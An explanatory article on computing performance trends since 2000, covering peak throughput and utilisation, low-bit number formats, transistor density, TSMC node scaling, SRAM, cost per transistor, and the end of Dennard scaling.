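# Trends in computing performance since 2000: hardware scaling, algorithmic gains and number formats

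## The quantities behind a speed-up

Computing performance is the amount of work a computer finishes in a given time. In November 2000 the fastest machine on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, was IBM's ASCI White at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It performed 4.9 trillion arithmetic operations a second, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001*. In November 2026 the fastest was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 quintillion operations a second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine's speed is about 450,000 times ASCI White's.

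Headline speed-ups often combine several kinds of gain that are not reported separately. Since 2000, manufacturers have put more circuitry on each chip, designers have run more of it in parallel, and buyers have paid for bigger machines. Programmers have also stored numbers in fewer bits and found methods that need less arithmetic.

### Basic terms

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. A chip is a small piece of silicon that now carries billions of transistors wired into circuits. The number of transistors per chip has doubled repeatedly, a pattern that engineers call Moore's law. A bit is a single 0 or 1, the smallest unit of data.

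A core is a part of a chip that can run its own stream of instructions. A central processing unit (CPU) has from a few to a few hundred cores and is designed to run any program reasonably fast. A graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a chip for drawing images and has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. *Opportunities and Challenges for Next Generation Computing* (Hager, Hill and Yelick, 2015) classes the GPU as an accelerator, meaning specialised hardware that does some tasks faster, or with less energy, than a general-purpose core. AI accelerators are GPUs and similar chips that suit the arithmetic of neural networks.

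A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of numbers that can include fractions. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second, with prefixes for large values: giga for a billion, tera for a trillion, peta for a thousand trillion and exa for a million trillion. Many chips multiply and add in a single step. The research institute Epoch AI counts that step as two FLOP to match how chip makers report speed (*Estimation*).

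A number format defines how a computer stores a number in bits. FP64, the "double precision" of scientific computing, takes 64 bits, BF16 takes 16 and NVFP4 takes roughly 4. More bits give more precision but, as Epoch AI notes in its hardware database, they also need more storage and computation. The same chip therefore has a different top speed in each format, so a FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret without knowing the format.

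### The run-time equation

One equation connects these quantities:

> run time = operations needed ÷ (peak throughput × utilisation)

Peak throughput is the most operations per second the hardware could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. It can be calculated without running a program. ASCI White, for example, had 8,192 processors running at 375 MHz, and TOP500 (2001) lists its peak as 12,288 gigaFLOP/s, which is exactly four operations per processor per clock cycle.

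Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real program achieves. The TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, a test that solves a large system of linear equations in double precision. ASCI White's first score of 4.9 teraFLOP/s was 40% of its peak. By June 2001 the same machine scored 7.2 teraFLOP/s, or 59% of its peak, which was almost 1.5 times its first score.

Utilisation also depends on the program. LineShine, which leads both the Linpack and HPCG rankings, has a peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s, according to the Russian trade outlet ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Its Linpack utilisation is therefore 80%. On HPCG, a benchmark with a different pattern of work, it scores 22 petaFLOP/s according to Xinhua, which is 0.8% of the peak.

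AI training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters to fit data. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50%, but recent figures can be lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes warming up again after restarts.

These percentages depend on a convention for which operations count. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, divides the operations per second that the model itself requires by the combined peak rate of all the chips. Anything else that takes time lowers the result. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, studied models that send each fragment of text through only a few of many sub-networks. In their early tests, speed fell as they added sub-networks, although the useful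 arithmetic per fragment barely changed. The computers still had to store, synchronise and update the idle sub-networks. The run-time equation has no term for moving data or holding it in memory, so the time these take shows up as lower utilisation.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues also use the equation in reverse, estimating the operations needed to train a model by multiplying training time, number of processors, peak speed and utilisation. Epoch AI applies this to ImageGPT, an image model that took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia V100s. At a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s per chip and a guessed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Any error in the utilisation figure changes the total by the same proportion.

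### A speed-up is a product of three ratios

Write the equation once for an old system and once for a new one, then divide the first by the second. The result is:

> speed-up = (old operations ÷ new operations) × (new peak ÷ old peak) × (new utilisation ÷ old utilisation)

The first ratio is the saving from a better method, the second is the gain in peak throughput, and the third is the change in how much of that peak the program reaches.

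Suppose someone repeated the ImageGPT run on B300 chips with 21% utilisation, as reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The report lists a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s for its version of the chip.

| | V100 | B300 | Contribution to speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Peak throughput, 16-bit | 125 teraFLOP/s | 2,250 teraFLOP/s | 18 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 21% | 0.7 |
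| Chip-days | 2,500 | about 198 | 12.6 |

The speed-up is 18-fold according to the specification sheets, but the user gets 12.6-fold. If a better training method then halved the number of operations, the speed-up would double to about 25-fold and the job would take 99 chip-days. Someone who compared only the original and final chip-days could easily attribute the whole 25-fold speed-up to the chip.

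### Where number formats fit

Using fewer bits per number raises peak throughput on the same chip. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) reports that the peak throughput of matrix multiplication in a 4-bit format is four times that of BF16 on Nvidia's GB200 and six times on the GB300.

The measured gain is smaller than the fourfold increase in peak speed. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on GB200 chips, first in BF16 and then with Nvidia's software for NVFP4. Speed rose from 18,812 to 27,622 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip, a factor of 1.47. The arithmetic per token was the same, so utilisation must have fallen to about 0.37 times its BF16 level, from 43.6% of the 16-bit peak to about 16% of the 4-bit peak. Part of the network stayed in BF16, so the fourfold increase did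 not apply to the whole job.

The number of operations can change too. After 160 billion tokens, Hu's NVFP4 model had a training loss (its error in predicting the next token) 1.34% above that of the BF16 model. On a separate fixed stream of text, the gap was about 0.4%. Hu ran each version once, so some of this difference may be due to chance. But to match the BF16 model's quality, the 4-bit model would have to train on more tokens, which takes more operations. Training on 47% more tokens would cancel its entire speed advantage.

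Hu did not measure how many more tokens it would take. Nvidia compared two 4-bit formats and found that a model trained in MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match the loss of the same model trained in NVFP4. An increase of that size would reduce a 1.47-fold speed-up to 1.08-fold. This is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because Nvidia's comparison did not include a 16-bit run.

More training may not always close the gap. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, fitted a formula in which low-bit arithmetic acts partly like a smaller model and partly like less training data. Users can make up for both with more operations. But the formula also has an error term that stays the same however large the model or the dataset. If that is right, a given 4-bit method cannot reach some levels of quality, and the operations ratio for those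 levels has no finite value. Their experiments stopped at 0.9 billion parameters, so the size of this term in the largest models is an open question.

*A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (2020) describes iterative refinement, a scientific computing method in which a program solves a problem in a lower-precision format and then corrects the answer with extra steps in double precision. The method is faster overall when the corrections take less time than the first solution saves.

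### Growth rates and what they add up to

If a quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year, it doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln *g* years, and after *t* years it has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. For growth of 41% a year, *g* is 1.41, so the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln 1.41, or 0.693 ÷ 0.344, which is about two years.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|
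| 2.3 years | 35% | 20× | 2,500× |
| 2 years | 41% | 32× | 8,200× |
| 1.7 years | 50% | 59× | 40,000× |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,000× | 67 million× |
| 9 months | 152% | 10,000× | 27 billion× |

Some publications express growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter in three equivalent forms: 2.5 times a year, a doubling every nine months, and 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

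Small differences in annual growth rates compound into large ones over the 26 years from 2000 to 2026. The rates in the top two rows of the table differ by six percentage points, and the resulting totals differ by more than a factor of three. Even rounding matters, because 35% a year compounds to a factor of about 2,400 and 36% to about 3,000.

Uncertainty in the measured rates matters much more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 1.38 times a year for the 16-bit speed of AI chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.28 to 1.48. Over 26 years, the low end compounds to a speed-up of about 600 times and the high end to about 27,000 times. An estimate that extends a short trend over a quarter of a century is therefore likely to be accurate only to about an order of magnitude. Where measurements exist for both ends of the period, dividing the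 later one by the earlier one is safer.

### Faster per what?

Speed per chip at a fixed number format has grown fairly slowly. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the rise at 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic.

Speed per watt has grown at a similar rate, about 40% a year for leading AI chips according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. An older comparison gives nearly the same rate. Hager and colleagues compared a Cray-2, a 1980s supercomputer that did nearly 2 gigaFLOP/s on nearly 200 kilowatts, with a 2015 pocket device that had similar performance on less than 10 watts. Speed per watt therefore rose by a factor of at least 20,000 in about 30 years, or some 39% a year.

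Epoch AI finds that the speed per dollar of AI chips sold since 2023 has grown 49% a year after inflation, with a plausible range of 36 to 66%. The series covers only three years, and speed per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Epoch AI also uses a different unit from Rahman's. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the width shows no gain.

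Performance has grown fastest for whole machines. Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit peak throughput of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Chip speed grew faster in these machines than for AI chips in general because the top machines use the top chips. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power by a factor of 2.0, so most of the growth in performance came from larger budgets and electricity supplies.

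From ASCI White to LineShine, the Linpack speed of the top system on the TOP500 list grew by an average of 65% a year, doubling about every 17 months. The number of cores increased about 1,700 times and the Linpack speed per core about 270 times.

The trends diverge because a buyer can get a faster machine by adding chips, and a designer can get a faster chip by making it larger, more expensive and more power-intensive, without changing performance per dollar or per watt. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold.

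## Transistor density and the cost of a transistor

A designer can add arithmetic units to a chip by making it larger or by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre. People now use "Moore's law" for several claims besides the doubling of transistors per chip, and those claims stopped being true at different times.

### What Moore predicted

The prediction comes from a four-page magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, in which Gordon Moore (1965) asked how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each one as cheap as possible. Adding components at first lowers the cost of each, because they share the same silicon and package. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some point the cost of discarded chips outweighs the saving. In 1965 components were cheapest at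 about 50 per chip. That number had doubled roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost of each component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn the trend line through only five data points.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, published *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), which split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. The largest chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold. Together these explain a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", such as wasting less space between components. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he lowered the forecast to a doubling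 every two years by the end of the 1970s.

Both papers count the components on a whole chip, so the count rises when chips get larger as well as when transistors get smaller. People now attribute three simpler claims to Moore, that transistor density doubles every two years, that the cost of a transistor keeps falling, and that computers double in speed.

Moore's forecast was about transistor counts, but for a long time processor speed also nearly doubled with each generation of chips. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, attributes this to two factors. Each generation ran at a clock rate about 1.4 times higher. It also had twice the transistors, and because a core's performance rises roughly with the square root of its transistor count, this added another factor of 1.41, for a combined gain of 1.97 times. Clock rates stopped rising at that pace in about 2005, when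 Dennard scaling broke down, so doubling the transistors no longer doubled the speed of a single core.

### Why node names stopped measuring a length

Manufacturers sell each generation of chipmaking, or process node, under a name such as "7 nm" or "N3". The number was once a real length. A transistor's gate is the electrode that switches the current on and off, and until the mid-1990s its length was about equal to the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from one wire to the next. Both shrank by about 30% per generation, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and doubled the density.

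Manufacturers then began to shrink the gate faster than everything else to gain speed. Samuel Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, reports that transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the length in the node's name. Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch, and "7-nanometer" transistors have 15 nm gates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*.

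Node names still shrank by the old factor of 0.7. Mark Bohr, then Intel's director of process architecture, complained in 2017 that some companies had moved to a new name with little or no gain in density. Pell reprints the complaint in full in *Intel on Moore's Law*. Intel had a commercial reason to complain, because its own node names had begun to look old next to its competitors'.

Jones (2018), in *Leading Edge Logic Comparison*, tested how far the names had drifted by plotting them against calculated density for four manufacturers. The best fit was:

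> node name in nm ≈ 184 × (million transistors per mm²)^−0.706

Intel's 10 nm process has 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre. Under the formula, that density corresponds to a 7.1 nm node, so Intel's "10 nm" process was similar in density to other companies' "7 nm" processes.

Paolo Gargini, who leads an industry roadmap group, has proposed replacing a process's single-number name with its real dimensions. A 5 nm process would become G48M36T1, for 48 nm between gates, 36 nm between wires and one tier of transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, still uses single, shrinking numbers and now has nodes called A14 and A13, for 1.4 and 1.3 nm.

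### How to calculate density

Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area gives a density, but the result depends heavily on the design. Bohr gave cache sizes and performance targets as reasons why two chips from the same process can differ widely. Bohr therefore revived an older formula based on standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic circuits. It uses a NAND gate, a very small cell with 4 transistors, and a scan flip-flop, a large cell that stores one bit and has 36 transistors according to Jones:

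> density = 0.6 × (4 ÷ NAND cell area) + 0.4 × (36 ÷ flip-flop cell area)

The weights reflect how common small and large cells are in typical designs. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* applies the formula to Intel's 10 nm process. The cells are 272 nm high and the gates are 54 nm apart. A NAND cell is three gate spacings wide, or 162 nm, so its area is about 44,000 square nanometres and its density is 90.8 million transistors per square millimetre. The flip-flop's density is about 121 million. The weighted result is 102.9 million, within about 2% of Intel's figure.

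The calculation also shows how a manufacturer can raise density without printing finer lines. Cell height is the number of wiring tracks multiplied by the distance between wires, so a cell with fewer tracks is smaller. Reducing the number of tracks is a modern version of Moore's "cleverness", and Jones found that manufacturers were relying on it more and more.

Bohr left out SRAM, the fast memory used in processor caches, because its density is so different. According to Samuel Moore, the SRAM in one test chip made with TSMC's 5 nm process held the equivalent of 286 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's own "chip density" measure assumes a chip with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, which handle continuous signals such as those on external connections. A density figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what mix of circuits it covers.

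### The record since 2000

Intel's *14 nm technology fact sheet* lists a density of 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre and a logic area 0.37 times that at 22 nm, which implies about 14 million transistors per square millimetre at 22 nm. MacSurfer's *IEDM 2017* (2017) reports that Intel doubled density with each generation from 45 nm to 22 nm. If density also doubled with each earlier generation, the 180 nm processes in use in 2000 had about 0.2 million transistors per square millimetre.

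| Process | Year | Logic density (million transistors per mm²) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 2000 | about 0.2 | worked back from 45 nm |
| Intel 45 nm | 2007 | about 3.5 | worked back from 22 nm |
| Intel 22 nm | 2011 | about 14 | worked back from 14 nm |
| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 37.5 | Intel |
| Intel 10 nm | announced 2017 | 100.8 | Intel |
| TSMC N3E | 2023 | about 240 | worked forward from 7 nm |

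The last row starts from Samuel Moore's round figure of 100 million for 7 nm processors and applies the gains estimated for TSMC's next two generations, 1.52 times for N5 and 1.56 times for N3E. These estimates come from Patel and Ahmad (2022) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*

On these figures, density grew about 1,100-fold in 23 years, doubling every 2.3 years on average. It doubled about every 1.9 years up to 2014 and about every 3.4 years after that. Both rates are approximate, because the early one depends partly on the assumed doublings and the later one partly on a switch from Intel to TSMC, but the slowdown is much larger than those uncertainties. Zhang also finds that density now takes more than three years to double.

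Intel disputed the slowdown at the time. AnandTech's *Intel's 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design* describes the company's 2017 slide, which showed a 2.7-fold increase in density from 14 nm to 10 nm. Chris Auth, an Intel vice president, argued that larger increases made up for the longer gaps between process generations and that Intel was still doubling density roughly every two years. His argument holds if the gap is no more than 2.9 years, which is how long a two-year doubling takes to produce a 2.7-fold increase.

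### What TSMC's own ratios add up to

TSMC publishes the density gain from each node to the next, and multiplying these gains gives the trend from 2020 to 2028. N5 entered mass production in 2020, N3E in 2023 and N2 in 2025. A14 should follow in 2028, according to *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Step | Mixed chip | Logic only | SRAM cell |
|---|---|---|---|
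| N5 to N3E | 1.3 | 1.56 to 1.6 | 1.0 |
| N3E to N2 | 1.15 | 1.14 to 1.19 (inferred) | 1.2 |
| N2 to A14 | 1.2 | 1.23 | no figure |
| Whole period | 1.8 | 2.2 to 2.3 | |

If transistor density doubled every two years, it would grow by a factor of 16 in eight years. The density of TSMC's mixed chip grows by a factor of 1.8 over the same period, equivalent to doubling every nine and a half years. The follow-up node, A13, is due in 2029 and adds only about 6%.

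The ratios can be multiplied only if each one starts from the node where the previous one ended. Sources disagree on the baseline for the first ratio, 1.3. A table in Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists it as the gain of N3E over N3, while Patel and Ahmad give N5 as the baseline. Only N5 makes sense, because N3E is a relaxed version of N3 with slightly lower logic density. The other two baselines are clearly N3E for N2 and N2 for A14.

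The gains are larger for logic alone. *TSMC's 3nm Node*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that TSMC originally promised 1.6 and 1.7 times the logic density of N5 for its two 3 nm processes. Patel and Ahmad give 1.56 for one version of N3E, measured on an Arm processor core. At that ratio, moving a 100 mm² chip with TSMC's standard mix from N5 to N3E would shrink its 50 mm² of logic to 32 mm². Its 30 mm² of SRAM would stay the same size, and its 20 mm² of analog circuits would shrink to about 18 mm² if the 1.1-fold analog gain that TSMC gave for the original N3 applies. The whole chip would take up about 80 mm², a density gain of 1.25 times, which is close to TSMC's figure of 1.3.

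The logic-only ratio for N2 is missing, but running the same calculation backwards gives an estimate. The 100 mm² chip shrinks to 87 mm². SRAM takes up 25 mm² of that and analog circuits 18 to 20 mm², which leaves 42 to 44 mm² for logic that previously took up 50 mm². Logic density therefore rises by a factor of about 1.14 to 1.19. Even logic density only slightly more than doubled over the eight years.

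These figures also come from the manufacturer, whose earlier figures have been too high. TSMC announced a 1.84-fold gain in logic density for N5, but Patel and Ahmad, citing the chip-industry publication Angstronomics, put the real gain at 1.52-fold.

### SRAM stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, and large caches contain hundreds of millions of these cells. The densest cell in N5 occupies 0.021 square micrometres. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that the original N3 shrank the cell by 5%, to 0.0199, and that N3E returned it to 0.021. A chip designer who moved from N5 to N3E could fit over 50% more logic into the same area but no more memory.

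SRAM scaling had been falling behind logic scaling since 2018. Fukuzaki explains in *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* that manufacturers had been making logic cells shorter by removing fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current, but could not do the same with SRAM cells.

WikiChip Fuse illustrates the effect with a hypothetical chip of 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. On TSMC's older N16 process, the chip covers 255 mm², and the memory takes up 17.6% of that. On N5, it covers 56 mm², with 22.5% taken up by memory. On N3, the logic shrinks again, but the memory takes up the same 12.6 mm² as on N5, almost 30% of the 44 mm² chip. The N3 figures were preliminary, and the example leaves out analog circuits.

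Since larger caches now take up proportionally more chip area, some designers have moved them off the main chip. Patel and Ahmad expected many companies to put only their logic on 3 nm silicon and to keep SRAM and analog circuits on older, cheaper processes, in separate small chips called chiplets. AMD already stacks extra cache on top of some processors.

The SRAM cell in N2 measures about 0.0175 square micrometres, 17% less than in N3E, which raises memory density from 31.8 to 38 megabits per square millimetre. Tom's Hardware attributes this mainly to a new kind of transistor in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. The cell had not shrunk between N5 in 2020 and N3E in 2023, so the 17% is the total reduction over five years.

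### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

Density matters to a buyer mainly because of its effect on cost:

> cost per transistor = cost of 1 mm² of finished silicon ÷ working transistors per mm²

A denser process makes transistors cheaper only if density rises faster than the manufacturing cost per square millimetre. Patel and Ahmad, relying partly on industry rumours, put the price of an N3E wafer (the silicon disc on which manufacturers make many chips at once) about 35% above that of an N5 wafer. At that price, cost per transistor falls by about 13% for the densest logic but rises by about 4% for TSMC's standard mixed chip.

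Wafers have become more expensive because finer patterns take more work. TSMC's N3 process needs extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints with light of very short wavelength, and some layers need more than one exposure. In *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, James attributes the higher cost to these repeated exposures. N3E returned some layers to a single exposure and cut the number of extreme ultraviolet layers from 25 to 19, which lowered the cost but also reduced the density somewhat.

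Sources disagree about how long the cost of a transistor has been flat. At a 2023 industry conference, Milind Shah, whom TechSpot's *Google IT hardware manager says Moore's Law has been dead* identifies as Google's head of chip packaging, showed a chart of the cost of 100 million gates at each node. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes that cost as flat or rising since the 28 nm process, which TSMC put into mass production around 2012. Each earlier generation had cut the cost by about 30%. Or-Bach made the same claim in 2014 and later presented Shah's chart as confirmation, but runs a company that promotes stacked chips as the alternative to shrinking transistors.

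Other evidence suggests that transistor costs flattened later than 2012. Patel and Ahmad call the improvement from N5 to N3E the weakest for any major process in over 50 years. That improvement was at most about 15% more transistors per dollar, so the generations between 28 nm and N5 must have improved by more than 15%, and costs can't have been flat since 2012. Intel's manufacturing chief, Stacy Smith, insisted in 2017 that progress would not be "choked off by economics". Both sides could be partly right if they have different circuits in mind, because N3E gives more transistors per dollar for pure logic but fewer for a mixed chip.

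Sources disagree less about the newest nodes. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the cost per unit of wafer area now rises faster than density. This view carries some weight because Hutcheson, an analyst at the research company TechInsights, had defended Moore's law for 40 years.

One of Hutcheson's supporting calculations in *Moore's Law broken?* shows a rise in the cost of a transistor only in current dollars. It assumes general inflation of 4% a year, or 8.2% over two years, and a density gain of only 7% in that time. If wafer prices just keep up with inflation, each transistor costs about 1% more in current dollars but 6.5% less in real terms. The argument therefore depends on how much wafer prices rise beyond inflation, and Hutcheson does add that more complex processes push them up further. Hutcheson also recalls that Moore, in the 1990s,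 expected the law to fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30%. If Moore meant the rise per generation, N3E already exceeds that limit.

For nodes after N3E, only estimates are available. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, uses a private cost model of a large AI chip to estimate that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and roughly $11 at A16, a version of N2 for data centres that TSMC expects to produce in volume from 2027. The A16 estimate ranges from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars, and Bajarin is more confident in the increase than in the exact amounts.

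The $11 figure implies a steep rise in the cost of silicon. By TSMC's ratios, A16 is about 1.6 times as dense as N5 on a mixed chip, so for a transistor to cost twice as much, each square millimetre of working silicon would have to cost about 3.3 times as much. By Bajarin's own figures, the cost of building a factory with the same output less than doubles, from about $16 billion to $28–30 billion. The rest of the increase would have to come from higher operating costs and margins, more defective chips or a lower real density. An increase in cost per transistor is therefore plausible, but a doubling needs stronger evidence.

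TSMC's 2019 blog post *Moore's Law is not Dead* defends the law by defining it more narrowly. It argues that people have confused the law with a doubling of speed and that "Moore's Law is about density". The post is right that the law isn't about speed, but Moore's 1965 forecast was for the number of components at the lowest cost per component, so leaving out cost removes the condition that defined the number. Even TSMC's own density ratios fall far short of a doubling every two years. The post's best argument is that manufacturers can raise the density of a whole system by placing several chips close together in one package.

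### More transistors per package

According to Nvidia, its Rubin GPU for AI has 336 billion transistors. Rubin needs two dies (pieces of silicon), joined by a fast link inside one package, because each is already as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 mm², which gives about 210 million transistors per square millimetre.

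Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) lists transistor counts of 80 billion for the H100 of 2022 and 208 billion for Blackwell. From the H100 to Rubin the count rose 4.2-fold in four years, slightly faster than the doubling every two years of Moore's law. But the H100 has one large die and Rubin has two, so the count per die rose only 2.1-fold, which corresponds to a doubling about every 3.7 years.

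The transistor count per die rose because of design as well as new processes, an influence Bohr had warned about. The count went up by 30% from the H100 to Blackwell, although both chips use processes from the N5 family.

The step from Blackwell to Rubin is a cleaner test of density, because both have two dies of the maximum size. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports 60% more transistors after the move to a 3 nm process. This is well above the 30 to 35% that TSMC's mixed-chip ratios would suggest, and about what its logic-only ratios predict. One likely reason is that Nvidia moved the circuits for external connections, which shrink poorly, onto separate chiplets. If Rubin's total of 336 billion transistors includes those on the chiplets, the gain per square millimetre is somewhat less than 60%.

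Moore wrote in 1965 that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts. Unlike shrinking transistors, adding a second die does not make each one cheaper, because the manufacturer has to make twice as much silicon to double the number of transistors, and then connect the two dies. Power use has also risen. Chu and colleagues give a maximum of 2,300 watts for Rubin, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell.

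## Clock speed, power and the turn to parallel chips

A processor's clock rate is the number of steps it takes per second. Clock rates rose with each generation of chips until about 2005, because smaller transistors switched faster and used less power. Chip makers can still add transistors, but since then most of the growth in performance has come from doing more operations at the same time.

### Dennard scaling

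Critchlow's *MOSFET Scaling* traces the theory of shrinking transistors to a paper that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in October 1974. Suppose a manufacturer divides every dimension of a transistor, and every voltage in the circuit, by the same factor *k*. Then:

1. The gate stores charge like a capacitor. Its capacitance is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator under it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k.
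2. To switch, the circuit has to move a charge equal to capacitance times voltage, which is now k² times smaller. The current that moves it is only k times smaller, so the delay falls by k and the clock can run k times faster.
3. Each switch uses energy in proportion to capacitance times voltage squared, which falls by k³.
4. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. The energy is k³ times lower and the clock k times faster, so the power of each transistor falls by k².
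5. The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, each using k² times less power. Power per area stays the same.

For the usual shrink of 30% per generation, the scaling factor k is about 1.43. According to BGU VLSI Systems Center's *Lecture 4*, this doubles the density, makes the clock 43% faster and cuts the energy per switch by 65%. Each transistor uses about half the power, even though it switches more often.

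Real chips never followed Dennard scaling exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005) show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, then began to fall in step with transistor size. Clock rates also rose about twofold per generation, well above the 1.4-fold that Zhang gives and that Dennard scaling explains. Much of the additional increase came from deeper pipelines, which split the work into shorter steps so that less has to happen in each clock cycle. The extra speed also increased power use. Power per area rose about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, so chips were already running hot when the voltage stopped falling.

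### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. A little current still leaks through below the threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The rate of this growth depends on temperature, which does not change when the transistor shrinks.

Horowitz and colleagues give an example in which a hundredfold change in leakage corresponds to a change of about 160 millivolts in threshold voltage, or a factor of ten for every 80 millivolts. If the threshold is 300 millivolts, one more generation of Dennard scaling would lower it to 210 millivolts and double the number of transistors, each of which would leak about 13 times as much.

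Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage slows a circuit, because a transistor's current depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Designers can minimize energy use at a given speed by choosing the two voltages together. At that minimum, leakage takes about 30% as much power as the useful switching, according to Horowitz and colleagues, so much of the leakage in a fast chip is deliberate.

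Dennard reached a similar conclusion about his own rule in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), which put the turning point at the 90 nm generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages any further would have raised total power for the same performance. Manufacturing variation also made leakage vary tenfold between chips, so designers had to leave a margin for the bad ones. Without that margin, a chip could have used about half the energy per operation.

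The power formula also shows what happens once the voltage stops falling. The table uses a k of about 1.4, which doubles density in each generation.

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage | ÷ 1.4 | same | same |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | same |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | same | ÷ 1.4 |
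| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per area | same | × 2 | × 1.4 |

If clock speeds had kept rising, power per unit of area would have quadrupled in two generations, as Dennard and colleagues also calculated. Even at a fixed clock speed, a chip with all its transistors active gives off 1.4 times as much heat per unit of area with each new generation.

Intel cancelled its projects for faster single-core processors in 2004, as Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2026) recount in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the opening chapter of their textbook on computer architecture. The change is easy to see in the machines that manufacturers submitted to SPEC CPU, a widely used benchmark for processors. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, averaged their specifications for each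 version of the test:

| SPEC version | Average clock | Average cores | Average cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 319 MHz | 1.0 | 4.8 MB |
| 2000 | 2,220 MHz | 2.4 | 11.8 MB |
| 2006 | 2,519 MHz | 8.3 | 19.4 MB |
| 2017 | 2,571 MHz | 16.5 | 30.8 MB |

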